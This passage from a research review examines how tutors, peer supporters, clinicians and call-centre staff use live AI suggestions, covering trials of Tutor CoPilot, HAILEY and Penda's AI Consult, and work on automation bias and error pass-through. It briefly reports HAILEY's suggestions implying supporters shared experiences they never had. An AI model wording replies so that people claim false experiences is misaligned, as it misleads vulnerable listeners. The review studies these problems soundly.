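In their messages, tutors with access more often asked pupils to explain their reasoning and less often gave generic praise such as "good job", which suggests how the tool helped. They gave away answers about as often as before. In interviews, some tutors said the suggestions were too advanced for the pupil's grade, so they simplified them. Tutors can make such corrections easily because they have been watching the child work, while the software works from only ten messages.

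The benefit may not last or accumulate. Wang and colleagues originally planned to judge the tool by end-of-year maths scores, but found no effect on those scores or on pupils' survey answers about their tutors. Both results are hard to interpret because the platform matched pupils with a different tutor almost at random each time, so few pupils had much exposure to the tool. The researchers estimate that a full year of access would raise test scores by 0.024 standard deviations, an effect so small that detecting it would take a trial of around 16,000 pupils. This estimate assumes that passing an exit ticket causes higher scores later, but passing may mostly identify pupils who would have done well anyway.

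### Suggested wording for peer supporters

TalkLife is an online platform where people with mental health problems support one another, mostly without training. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) recruited 300 TalkLife users to test a tool called HAILEY. Each participant wrote replies to ten posts. The 139 people randomly assigned to the AI group could click for help with a draft. HAILEY then suggested new sentences or replacements for existing ones, such as "It must be a real struggle!" in place of "Don't worry!"

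To protect users, the researchers ran the trial outside TalkLife, with old posts and no live listener. They removed any posts that mentioned suicide or self-harm. Participants could take as long as they liked, and the people who wrote the posts never rated the replies. The trial therefore tests whether suggestions improve the words of a supporter who has time to think. It provides little evidence about crisis lines, where the caller is waiting and may be in danger.

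Other TalkLife users, who had not written to anyone themselves, found the AI group's replies more empathic 46.9% of the time and the other group's 37.4% of the time, and judged the rest equal. A separate program that scores empathy from 0 to 6 gave the AI group an average of 1.77 and the other group 1.48. Sharma and colleagues report this as a 19.6% increase, which is accurate but sounds large for a gain of 0.29 points on a six-point scale. The human preferences are better evidence, since a program that looks for sympathetic phrases may favour replies written with software that supplies them.

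Beginners gained more here too, with empathy scores 34% higher with AI among people who had never done peer support and 13% higher among those who had. The researchers report a 39% gain for people who said they found writing replies difficult, but they asked about difficulty only at the end, when access to the tool could have affected the answer.

Simpler measures might achieve as much. Both groups first read a short introduction to empathy, and even the group without AI scored 1.48, compared with 1.11 for the original TalkLife replies to the same posts. That difference is larger than the one between the two groups. Part of it probably arose because people who volunteer for such a study care more than the average user, rather than because of the introduction.

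Rating a reply's wording also doesn't show whether the reply is true. One participant complained that the suggestions repeatedly implied that the participant had been through the same thing as the person asking for help. A supporter who used such a suggestion unedited would be claiming an experience they never had, and that claim might raise the reply's rating.

### Warnings during clinic visits in Nairobi

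Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year under supervision, see most patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, works from the clinician's notes rather than the spoken conversation. Each time she finishes a part of the electronic record, such as the patient's history or the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It displays a green tick, a yellow bell that she can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing. Warnings include a reason and a suggested action.

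Penda first considered running the check when the patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, this was too late, because clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it uncomfortable to take it back. Penda moved the check earlier and got the average response time below three seconds, so that clinicians could change their minds before telling the patient the plan.

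Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave an AI decision-support tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. Doctors who did not know which group a visit belonged to then rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. By these ratings, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors after the first month. That is one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits.

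The warnings had much less effect in the first month than later. Penda ran the software silently for the comparison group, so it could count the share of visits in each group that ended with a red alert unresolved. At the start this was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were doing little about them. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts, judged them generally sound, and began a campaign in which respected colleagues coached clinicians one-to-one and managers told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The share fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for the rest. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been chance, to 13%. Coaching probably explains much of this improvement, though Penda had also made the software faster and improved its instructions during the first month.

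The doctors who rated the visits could judge only what the clinicians had written down. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it.

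The results for patients were less encouraging, with no significant difference between the groups in how many felt better. In follow-up calls about a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, but about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' reactions can also be a poor guide to whether advice was right. When clinicians had prescribed inappropriate medicines, 7.9% of patients later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% when all the medicines were appropriate. Korom and colleagues think patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed.

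*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a second trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, that measured patients' outcomes properly. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of family doctors, who did not know which group a patient was in, then decided whether treatment had failed. Failure meant the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or specialist care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

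Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. In one clinic, for example, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. Neither figure shows a reliable effect. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. They estimated that the plausible effect ranged from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

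The notes improved again, with better ratings for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. Penda's drug costs also fell slightly. Spending on antibiotics dropped by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model. Patient satisfaction was equal in both groups, as was the median visit length of 11 minutes. In the earlier study, clinicians with the tool had taken about three minutes longer.

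Agweyu and colleagues also examined how well clinicians checked the software's advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision justified 28% of the time. Since nearly all the alerts were sound, clinicians must often have set aside good advice. The trial offered them no incentives to follow it. No serious harm could be traced to the tool, but a trial of this size can't rule out rare harms.

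One case shows how an alert can help without requiring much trust. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Penda clinician, Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect. She listened to the baby's chest, heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. She says she would have missed it on any other day. Even a wrong alert would have been safe here, because she could check it with her stethoscope before telling the family anything.

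### What may separate the successes from the dispatch result

The Copenhagen results differ from those of the other trials partly because the researchers measured different things. The gains with HAILEY and in the first Penda study were in how other people rated written text. When researchers followed Penda's patients, they found no significant effect, and neither did Blomberg and colleagues when they checked dispatchers against a registry. Of these tools, only Tutor CoPilot clearly improved something the listener did unaided.

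The speakers also had different amounts of room to improve. Copenhagen's dispatchers missed fewer than one in ten of the cardiac arrests counted in the trial. Pupils of unassisted tutors failed or skipped 38% of their exit tickets, and the doctors who rated Penda's notes found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues cite an earlier review in which dispatchers' recognition rates ranged from 46% to 98%, so the same cardiac-arrest alert might achieve more in a weaker emergency service. This is conjecture, since the only randomised trial of the alert took place in a service that was already doing fairly well.

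Other explanations are even more speculative, because the trials differed in many ways at once. One is that the form of the help may have mattered. Tutors and peer supporters got words they could use, while dispatchers got a conclusion and had to decide whether to believe it. A system that suggested the next question to ask about the patient's breathing might suit dispatchers' work better. In the closest thing to a direct comparison, Sharma and colleagues gave 30 extra participants access to an empathy score for their drafts but no suggested wording. These participants found the scores harder to act on, but the effect on their replies was unclear because human judgments conflicted with the software's scores.

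Time to think may also explain the difference. The dispatcher had to weigh the warning while questioning a frightened caller, whereas the tutor could wait for a quiet moment to ask for help. However, letting speakers ask for help is not enough by itself. Clinicians had to click a button to use an earlier version of AI Consult. They did so in about 60% of visits and often disregarded advice that Penda's reviewers considered correct.

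Blomberg and colleagues' own explanation, that dispatchers had too little training, has the most support, because unresolved alerts at Penda fell by about half once coaching began. But nearly all of Penda's alerts were sound. The same coaching in Copenhagen would have taught dispatchers to act on warnings that were wrong four times out of five. Even at Penda, a clinician whose manager compares her unresolved alerts with her colleagues' has a reason to resolve the few unsound ones too.

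## Why speakers follow or ignore a suggestion

A speaker can err by passing on a bad suggestion or ignoring a good one. Copenhagen's dispatchers and Penda's clinicians sometimes ignored good suggestions. For decades, psychologists have studied how people take advice, usually with participants who work alone, give numerical answers and have time to think. Their results explain part of what speakers do, but live conversation differs from those experiments in important ways.

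### How far people move towards advice

In the standard experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final answer. Researchers express the result as the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a man guesses a parcel from abroad will take 20 days to arrive. He sees advice of 30 days and settles on 23. He has moved three days out of a possible ten, so the weight he gave the advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, 0.5 means he averaged it with his own guess, and 1 means he adopted it.

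People usually move their estimates less than halfway toward another person's advice, even in tasks where averaging the two would be more accurate. A common explanation is that they know the reasons behind their own estimate but not the adviser's.

People may give more or less weight to advice from a computer than to advice from a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference was weaker among experts and when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. The finding contradicted the common belief that people distrust algorithms. According to Logg and colleagues, that belief grew gradually from anecdotes such as experts' sceptical reaction in the 1950s to evidence that simple formulas predicted better than they did.

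People who have just watched an algorithm make a mistake tend to return to human judgement, even when the algorithm is more accurate. They also prefer their friends' recommendations to an algorithm's on matters of taste, such as books, films and jokes. According to a review of this research by Ni and colleagues, aversion to algorithms is weaker when people see the task as objective, understand how the algorithm works, or can adjust what it produces.

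A beginner in a call centre meets most of the conditions for algorithm appreciation. Refund rules are a matter of fact, she can edit the suggestion, and she has no firm answer of her own. Experienced speakers often have their own answer, which is consistent with the lower use among Alibaba's top performers. Still, they were only slightly more sceptical of the suggestions. In an anonymous survey five months after the trial, high performers rated their quality at 3.72 out of 5, compared with 3.83 among low performers.

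Aversion also depends on seeing the algorithm fail, and speakers often don't. If the shop's card gives the wrong refund period, the customer discovers the error a week later and probably reaches a different speaker. Speakers do notice failures during the conversation, such as a garbled phone number, so their trust may depend more on the quality of the transcript than on the quality of the advice.

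### Errors of commission and omission

Research on automation bias began with automatic aids that monitor machines. In a typical experiment, a participant in a simulated cockpit watches instruments while an aid reports problems. At some point the aid fails to report a fault, or recommends an action that the instruments contradict. A participant who misses the fault because the aid did not report it makes an omission error, and one who follows the wrong recommendation makes a commission error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises evidence of both errors in aviation and monitoring tasks.

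The participant in such an experiment has the correct information on the instruments but doesn't use it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes an influential 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey explained this as a problem of attention. People with several things to watch spend less time on whatever the automation seems to be handling.

In the refund call, reading out an obsolete thirty-day rule is a commission error. Failing to ask whether the customer had used the lamp, because the card did not include that question, would be an omission error. The omission is harder to find afterwards because the log contains no wrong suggestion, only a correct rule applied to the wrong case. Omission errors may also be more common with suggestion systems than with simple alarms, because a card that answers one question fluently gives the speaker the impression that it was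 the right question to ask.

Recent trials show how often knowledgeable people give up a correct answer when a language model contradicts it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions unaided and then with a language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and they switched to the correct answer 64% of the time when they had been wrong and the model was right. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, they gave up the correct answer 35% of the time, with a margin of error from 22% to 49%.

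Pathologists changed their minds less often, and a smaller share of their changes were corrections. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across the key 25% threshold to the AI's side. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 (about 7% of all assessments) replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. That balance depends on how often the AI was wrong, so it is a poor guide to other systems. After filtering, the researchers also had too little data for more than a descriptive analysis.

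A human with good AI advice does not reliably do better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with physicians. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnosis compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the third, published in 2026, AI advice improved diagnosis whether it came first or as a second opinion. Neither of the last two trials showed that physician and AI together beat the AI alone. A speaker's check adds accuracy only if he rejects more wrong suggestions than right ones, and these results show that even trained professionals often fail to do so.

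### Whether better advice makes people careless

If people watch reliable automation less closely, improving a suggestion system could weaken the human check on it. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, makes this argument with a simple model. A worker has to decide whether a job candidate is good, and a correct decision is worth 1 to him. He can rely on the AI or find out the truth himself at a cost C.

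After seeing the AI's signal, he believes the candidate has probability P of being good. If he relies on the AI, he picks the likelier option, and his chance of being wrong is P or 1 − P, whichever is smaller. He investigates only if that chance is larger than C, which means P lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, for example, he investigates only when his chance of being wrong would otherwise be more than one in ten.

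A more accurate AI pushes P towards 0 or 1, so the worker investigates less often and misses some errors he would otherwise have caught. In the model, decisions are perfect when the AI is useless, because he always investigates, and when it is flawless, but they are worse in between. He acts rationally throughout, skipping the check when the burden of checking outweighs the risk.

In the model, checking always reveals the truth. But a speaker who checks an outdated policy document can still be wrong, so his extra effort helps less than the model implies.

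Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates had strong enough maths skills to interview. The applications used data from people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so the right answers were known. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one of three AIs, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The table covers the last 32 applications, after a practice period, and leaves out recruiters who failed an attention check.

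| Accuracy of the AI | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters clearly adjusted their attention to what they knew about the AI. Those with the 75% version spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% version and followed the AI's advice much less. The evidence that they also decided better is much weaker, because their lead of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be chance. On a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence, their lead was larger but only borderline significant.

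The published figures are also hard to reconcile. Recruiters could follow a 75%-accurate AI 53% of the time and still be right 75% of the time only if they overruled about nineteen in twenty of its mistakes. That would be surprising, because recruiters were right 72% of the time unaided.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, also objects that the better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, so recruiters made its decisions worse by intervening. On these figures, they would have done better by being less attentive. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. He notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as numbers. Recruiters were told that one AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the other had performed "well" and made "some", so they may have been reacting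 to the wording.

The study suggests that speakers will check suggestions less as the suggestions improve, or as managers praise them more, and will then be less likely to challenge the errors that remain. This does not mean that a deployer should buy a worse system. Collins's objection is weaker in a call centre, because a speaker often has information that the software lacks, such as what the customer said two minutes ago. The speaker's intervention is most valuable in those cases.

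### Seconds to decide and ready-made words

A live suggestion usually reaches the speaker before he has committed to an answer. That leaves no first estimate to compare with his final answer, so nobody can calculate the weight of advice. If he sends a suggested reply offering thirty days, he may have changed his mind, had no opinion, or been about to say thirty anyway, and an adoption rate counts all three as following the suggestion.

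He also can't compromise the way the man with the parcel did. If he believes the refund period is fourteen days and the card shows thirty, offering twenty-two would make no sense. He has to choose one of the two, look up the refund period, or avoid giving a number.

Ready-made wording also spares the speaker from composing an answer, a step in which he might have noticed a gap in what he knows. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that fluent explanations make a language model's advice more credible. Convenience seems to matter too, judging by the log from the four-week trial at Alibaba. Speakers sent a growing share of suggestions with one click, while the share they edited first stayed about the same. They may have learned that the suggestions were good, or they may have stopped reading them closely.

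Time pressure adds to this. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) studied it in *Algorithm Reliance* with a simulated service desk. Roughly 400 participants (according to University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*) served a queue of computer-generated customers who each wanted a joke. Participants saw how the customer had rated four jokes and chose one of eight others to recommend. Most could click to see an algorithm's choice. In the busy condition, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average, according to the study's published instructions. Participants earned more for jokes that customers liked and for fast service, and time in line counted toward service time.

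Participants were more willing to take the algorithm's advice when the queue was busier or the algorithm was better. But only those with both a busier queue and the better algorithm worked faster than participants without an algorithm, even though everyone would have earned more by speeding up. The rest followed the advice without saving time because they stopped to consider whether to follow it. The group that sped up was especially quick in the later rounds, when they increasingly defaulted to the algorithm. Participants with the weaker algorithm made slightly worse recommendations than those without one.

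Jokes are a matter of taste and a bad one does no harm, so people may rely on suggestions about refunds or medicines to a different degree. But the distinction between following advice and following it quickly probably still applies. A speaker who reads a card, weighs it and accepts it may save very little time. Part of the speed a deployer hopes to gain from suggestions therefore comes from speakers deliberating less, which also makes them less effective at checking the suggestions.

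Ni and colleagues measured how long speakers took to adopt or reject a suggestion in about 74,000 Alibaba chats, and the averages for the five skill groups ranged from 6.1 to 7.7 seconds. In that time, a speaker had to read the diagnosis and proposed solution and compare them with the customer's messages, while handling an average of 2.7 chats at once. After the researchers adjusted for the day and other conditions, the most skilled speakers took no longer than the least skilled, so their lower use of suggestions does not seem to come from longer checking.

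Speakers were only slightly more likely to use a suggestion when its diagnosis matched the problem category recorded at the end of the chat. They adopted 22.8% of matching suggestions and 19.1% of the others. A mismatch does not always mean the suggestion was wrong, because the researchers matched categories by keyword and usually counted generic lines such as "How may I help you?" as mismatches. The true gap could also be smaller, because speakers choose the final category themselves and may simply record a diagnosis they accepted from the software.

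The evidence conflicts on whether speakers at Alibaba follow more suggestions when they are busy. In the later survey, with 834 responses, speakers could tick several conditions in which they tended to follow the software. The most common choice was peak hours or heavy workload, at 66.9%, while 52.4% ticked complex cases and only 8.8% a light workload. But in the trial's logs, a speaker's chance of using a suggestion fell by 0.6 percentage points for each additional chat they had open. Speakers who had been handling one more chat at a time than their colleagues before the trial used suggestions about 11 percentage points less, even after adjustment for experience and ratings.

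The survey and log findings could both be true, because peak hours and open chats measure different things. During a peak, customers queue and the speaker feels hurried in every chat, much as in Snyder and colleagues' experiment. With an extra chat open, the speaker may not look at the suggestion box before typing a familiar reply. The survey also asked people to recall their habits months afterwards, when everyone had the software. The logs are better evidence of what speakers did, but the effect within a speaker's own day is small compared with average use of 21.5%. Neither source justifies assuming that a heavier workload always raises reliance in live chat. The laboratory result may be a better guide to telephone calls, where the speaker has one conversation and can't leave it.

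### Pay, targets and blame

In Dell'Acqua's model, whether people check a suggestion depends on the burden of checking compared with the value of being right, and an employer influences both. A target for average handling time increases the burden of every check. A score based on customer ratings gives the speaker little reward for being right, since a pleasant wrong answer can earn five stars. Under those conditions, the speaker's pay and targets reward passing on suggestions unchecked.

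A target for adherence, the share of suggestions a speaker follows, puts even more pressure on him to follow them, because rejecting even a wrong card lowers his score. The risk of discipline may add to this pressure. A speaker who repeats a wrong card can point out that the system suggested it, but he has no such excuse if he departs from a card and is wrong. Employers can weaken that excuse by making workers responsible for verifying suggestions, as Cisco's guide does. But if they keep the handling-time target, they make the speaker responsible for checking suggestions without giving him time to do it.

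The experiments give only indirect evidence for this reasoning, because none compared workers under different pay schemes. Dell'Acqua's recruiters charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn up to $20 more for accuracy. Those with the 85% AI still spent no longer on an application than recruiters without AI. A bonus for accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee close checking, though the recruiters might have checked even less without it. Snyder and colleagues' participants all had a reason to hurry, so their study can't show what would have happened without one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

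The fall in unresolved alerts at Penda's clinics is the clearest sign that supervision changes what people do with suggestions, although coaching and comparisons by managers began there at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. In a call centre with outdated documents, the same pressure to comply would lead staff to pass on more of the documents' errors.

Speakers have motives besides pay and discipline, such as satisfaction in their work. Zhang and Narayandas asked customer service agents at the meal-delivery company to rate their mood at the end of each workday. Agents with AI help were more likely to feel neutral or better, but less likely to feel very happy rather than mildly or moderately happy. In interviews, agents said they found it satisfying to solve a customer's problem, and the researchers suspect that the software removed some of this satisfaction by turning the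 work into clicking.

The software improved mood and speed most among beginners. Zhang and Narayandas estimate that an average agent without the software needed more than a year's experience to feel as happy as a newcomer who had it. Newcomers therefore have a reason to rely on suggestions regardless of whether they are correct. Speakers who no longer feel that an answer is their own may also be less inclined to check it, but the study did not measure checking.

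### Remedies aimed at the speaker

A useful remedy makes speakers reject more of the wrong suggestions without rejecting more of the right ones. Many measures instead raise or lower trust in all suggestions, which helps only if speakers already trusted the system too little or too much.

Training can easily increase people's reliance on an algorithm. In *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, an earlier version of their study, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2022) found that teaching participants about the algorithm made them rely on it more, especially when the teaching described its benefits abstractly. This is useful to a deployer whose staff ignore good advice, but it prepares them poorly for bad advice. A sales pitch during a training session could unintentionally increase reliance in the same way.

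Training speakers on a system's specific weaknesses is more likely to improve their judgement. A speaker who knows that the transcript confuses "fifteen" with "fifty", or that documents lag behind policy changes by several days, knows which cards to doubt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among potential remedies for automation bias. Practice with feedback could help speakers form these expectations. Dell'Acqua told recruiters after each of their first twelve decisions whether they had been right. A deployer could do something similar by placing deliberately wrong suggestions, called seeded errors, in a test.

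*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI in some settings and reduced it in others. They reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with working it out alone. A card that shows the exact sentence of the refund policy beside the suggested answer should therefore help, because the speaker can quickly compare the two. A paragraph of plausible reasoning, or a link to a long document, leaves him with nearly as much work as before and a stronger impression that the answer has already been checked.

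The physicians' trial suggests how strong that impression can be. Physicians who were initially wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 34% when it didn't. Those who were initially right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without one. The citation may not account for the whole gap, because cited advice may have differed in other ways, such as how specific it was.

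If it does, whether citations help depends on how often the model is right when it disagrees with the physician. Take the disagreements in which one of them is right, and let q be the share in which the model is right. Physicians end up correct in 0.77q + 0.35(1 − q) of these cases with citations and in 0.34q + 0.92(1 − q) without them. The two are equal when q is 0.57, so citations improve decisions if the model is right in more than 57% of these cases and make them worse if it is right in fewer. The share will usually be above 57% for a beginner but may well be below it for an expert, so the same source link could help the beginner and mislead the expert.

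A confidence display might let speakers focus on doubtful cards. Dell'Acqua's recruiters looked longer when he told them their AI was less accurate, but he gave them one figure for the whole system, and Collins's objection about the adjectives also applies. A score on each card is useful only if low scores mark wrong answers. The score in Salesforce's system appears to measure whether the customer asked a question, so it would direct attention to the wrong cards.

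Having people decide before they see the AI's answer has better support. *Trusting the Tool* calls this a "cognitive forcing function", a design that makes people think for themselves first, and reports that such designs reduce over-reliance. They don't eliminate it. The physicians and the pathologists had both answered before they saw the advice, and the physicians still abandoned about a third of the correct answers that the model contradicted.

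A pause alone is less promising. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up a correct judgement about 7% of the time whether or not they were under time pressure, though time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger. A few seconds' delay before the "send" button works may therefore not lower that rate. The delay needs to give the speaker something to do, such as choosing the relevant rule or entering the delivery date.

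In live conversation, the speaker would have to give a quick answer before the card opens, such as refund or no refund, fourteen days or thirty. This would take a few seconds each time, which the listener on a telephone call would hear as silence. A deployer could limit the delay by requiring an answer only for suggestions that commit money or affect someone's safety. Recording these first answers would also let the deployer see when a card had changed a speaker's mind. However, participants in the studies behind this remedy had no one waiting for a reply, and a beginner who doesn't know the rule may guess and then accept the card.

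## How errors and slanted advice reach the listener

A speaker who sees a wrong suggestion may reject it, correct it or pass it on. So the number of wrong answers that reach listeners depends on how often the software is wrong and on whether speakers treat its wrong suggestions differently from its right ones. Slanted advice is harder to stop because every statement in it may be true.

### How much the speaker's choices filter out

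Let e be the share of suggestions that are wrong, r the share of right suggestions that speakers use, and w the share of wrong suggestions that they use. If speakers don't repair what they use, w is also the pass-through rate, the share of wrong suggestions that reaches the listener. Among all the suggestions that speakers pass on, the share that is wrong is then:

wrong share passed on = ew ÷ (ew + (1 − e)r)

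If speakers reject every wrong suggestion, w and the result are both zero. If they use wrong and right suggestions equally often, w equals r and the result is e. They still pass on fewer errors than the software makes, because they ignore some suggestions, but they would do just as well by ignoring suggestions at random.

In the Alibaba trial, speakers used roughly 22.8% of right suggestions (r) and 19.1% of wrong ones (w), if a suggestion counts as right when its diagnosis matched the category recorded at the end of the chat. If 10% of 1,000 suggestions were wrong, speakers would use 19 of the 100 wrong ones and 205 of the 900 right ones. About 8.5% of what they passed on would be wrong, only slightly less than the 10% they started with.

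Ni and colleagues also report the two rates by skill group, which allows the same calculation for the weakest and strongest speakers.

| Speakers, by earlier customer ratings | Use of matching suggestions | Use of other suggestions | Wrong suggestions passed on, per 1,000 shown | Wrong share of what they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.4% | 37.0% | 37 | 9.2% |
| Highest fifth | 19.7% | 15.5% | 16 | 8.0% |
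| All | 22.8% | 19.1% | 19 | 8.5% |

*The last two columns assume that 10% of suggestions are wrong.*

The weakest speakers would pass on more than twice as many errors as the strongest, mainly because they use more suggestions of every kind. They are only slightly worse at telling wrong suggestions from right ones.

These results depend on treating mismatches as errors, but many mismatches must have been harmless. The overall adoption rate of 21.5% implies that about a third of all suggestions counted as mismatches. Almost a quarter were generic lines, which counted as mismatches unless the customer was making contact for the first time, and another 7% counted because they contained none of the researchers' keywords.

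The trial's figures are compatible with perfect checking. If 10% of suggestions were wrong and speakers rejected every one, then to produce the published average they would have had to use about 27% of the harmless mismatches, not far above the 22.8% for matches. The proxy can also miss errors. A card that correctly identifies a refund problem but gives the wrong refund period counts as a match, so the trial provides almost no evidence about mistakes like the one in the lamp call. The 8.5% is best read as an example of how the formula works.

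Editing might repair some errors, but speakers at Alibaba rarely edited suggestions. They sent a suggestion unchanged in 17.1% of chats and edited one before sending it in 4.4%. If every edit removed the error, and speakers edited wrong suggestions as often as right ones, the share of wrong suggestions would fall only from 8.5% to 6.8%. People often leave suggested text alone even when they have more time. In an email experiment reported in *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), participants spent a median of nearly seven minutes on each reply. They accepted almost 80% of the suggestions they used without asking for refinement, and built 30% of emails entirely from suggestions, with no later edits.

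### Errors planted in messages to patients

Researchers can plant errors instead of relying on a proxy. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) did this with 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area. The doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and could edit each one before sending it. Four drafts contained serious errors. One got a drug's name wrong, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

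In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and the average doctor missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

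Doctors who edited a draft did not always correct its error. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unchanged, but at least 65% let each error through. So for any given error, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the draft but left the mistake in. A deployer that treats edits as evidence of careful reading would count these doctors as careful readers.

The study is small, with only four errors, so its pass-through rate of two thirds may not hold elsewhere. The doctors had no patient waiting for an answer, which should have made checking easier than in a live conversation. But they had to review a draft for every message, whereas clinicians at work ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health workers in New York used 19.4% of drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging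 through patient portals* also reports low use in live pilots and says clinicians almost always needed to edit drafts before sending them.

Ignoring a draft keeps its errors away from the patient, but clinicians ignore drafts for many reasons besides mistakes. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, examined 1,570 real messages at Stanford's hospitals and clinics to learn whether clinicians prefer the better drafts. The drafts that clinicians used contained 0.27 errors on average, compared with 0.69 in the drafts they discarded. Compared with the Alibaba figures, this suggests that clinicians choose much better than customer service agents. They were also far more selective, using only 132 of the 1,570 drafts.

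The AI checker that counted these errors was not very accurate. On 100 messages that a doctor also reviewed, it found 58% of the errors the doctor identified, and the doctor identified only 44% of the errors it flagged. The checker also judged the original draft, so the 0.27 figure may include errors that a clinician corrected before sending the reply.

The used and discarded drafts also differed in the kinds of errors they contained. Clinicians tended to avoid drafts that answered only part of the question, greeted the patient by the wrong name or drew on another patient's record. Subtler faults, such as failing to say that a symptom needed urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. Chen and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a busy clinician can see a wrong name at once but has to consider what the draft leaves out to notice a missing warning. The explanation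 is plausible, and the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation also missed warnings that a draft left out. But the increases were about one percentage point or less, which amounts to one or two cases at most, since the used drafts contained only 36 errors in all.

Experienced people pass on fewer of an AI's errors, but they still pass on some. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammogram study in which deliberately wrong AI suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 80% to 20% and that of very experienced ones from 82% to 46%.

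### Errors the speaker would have made anyway

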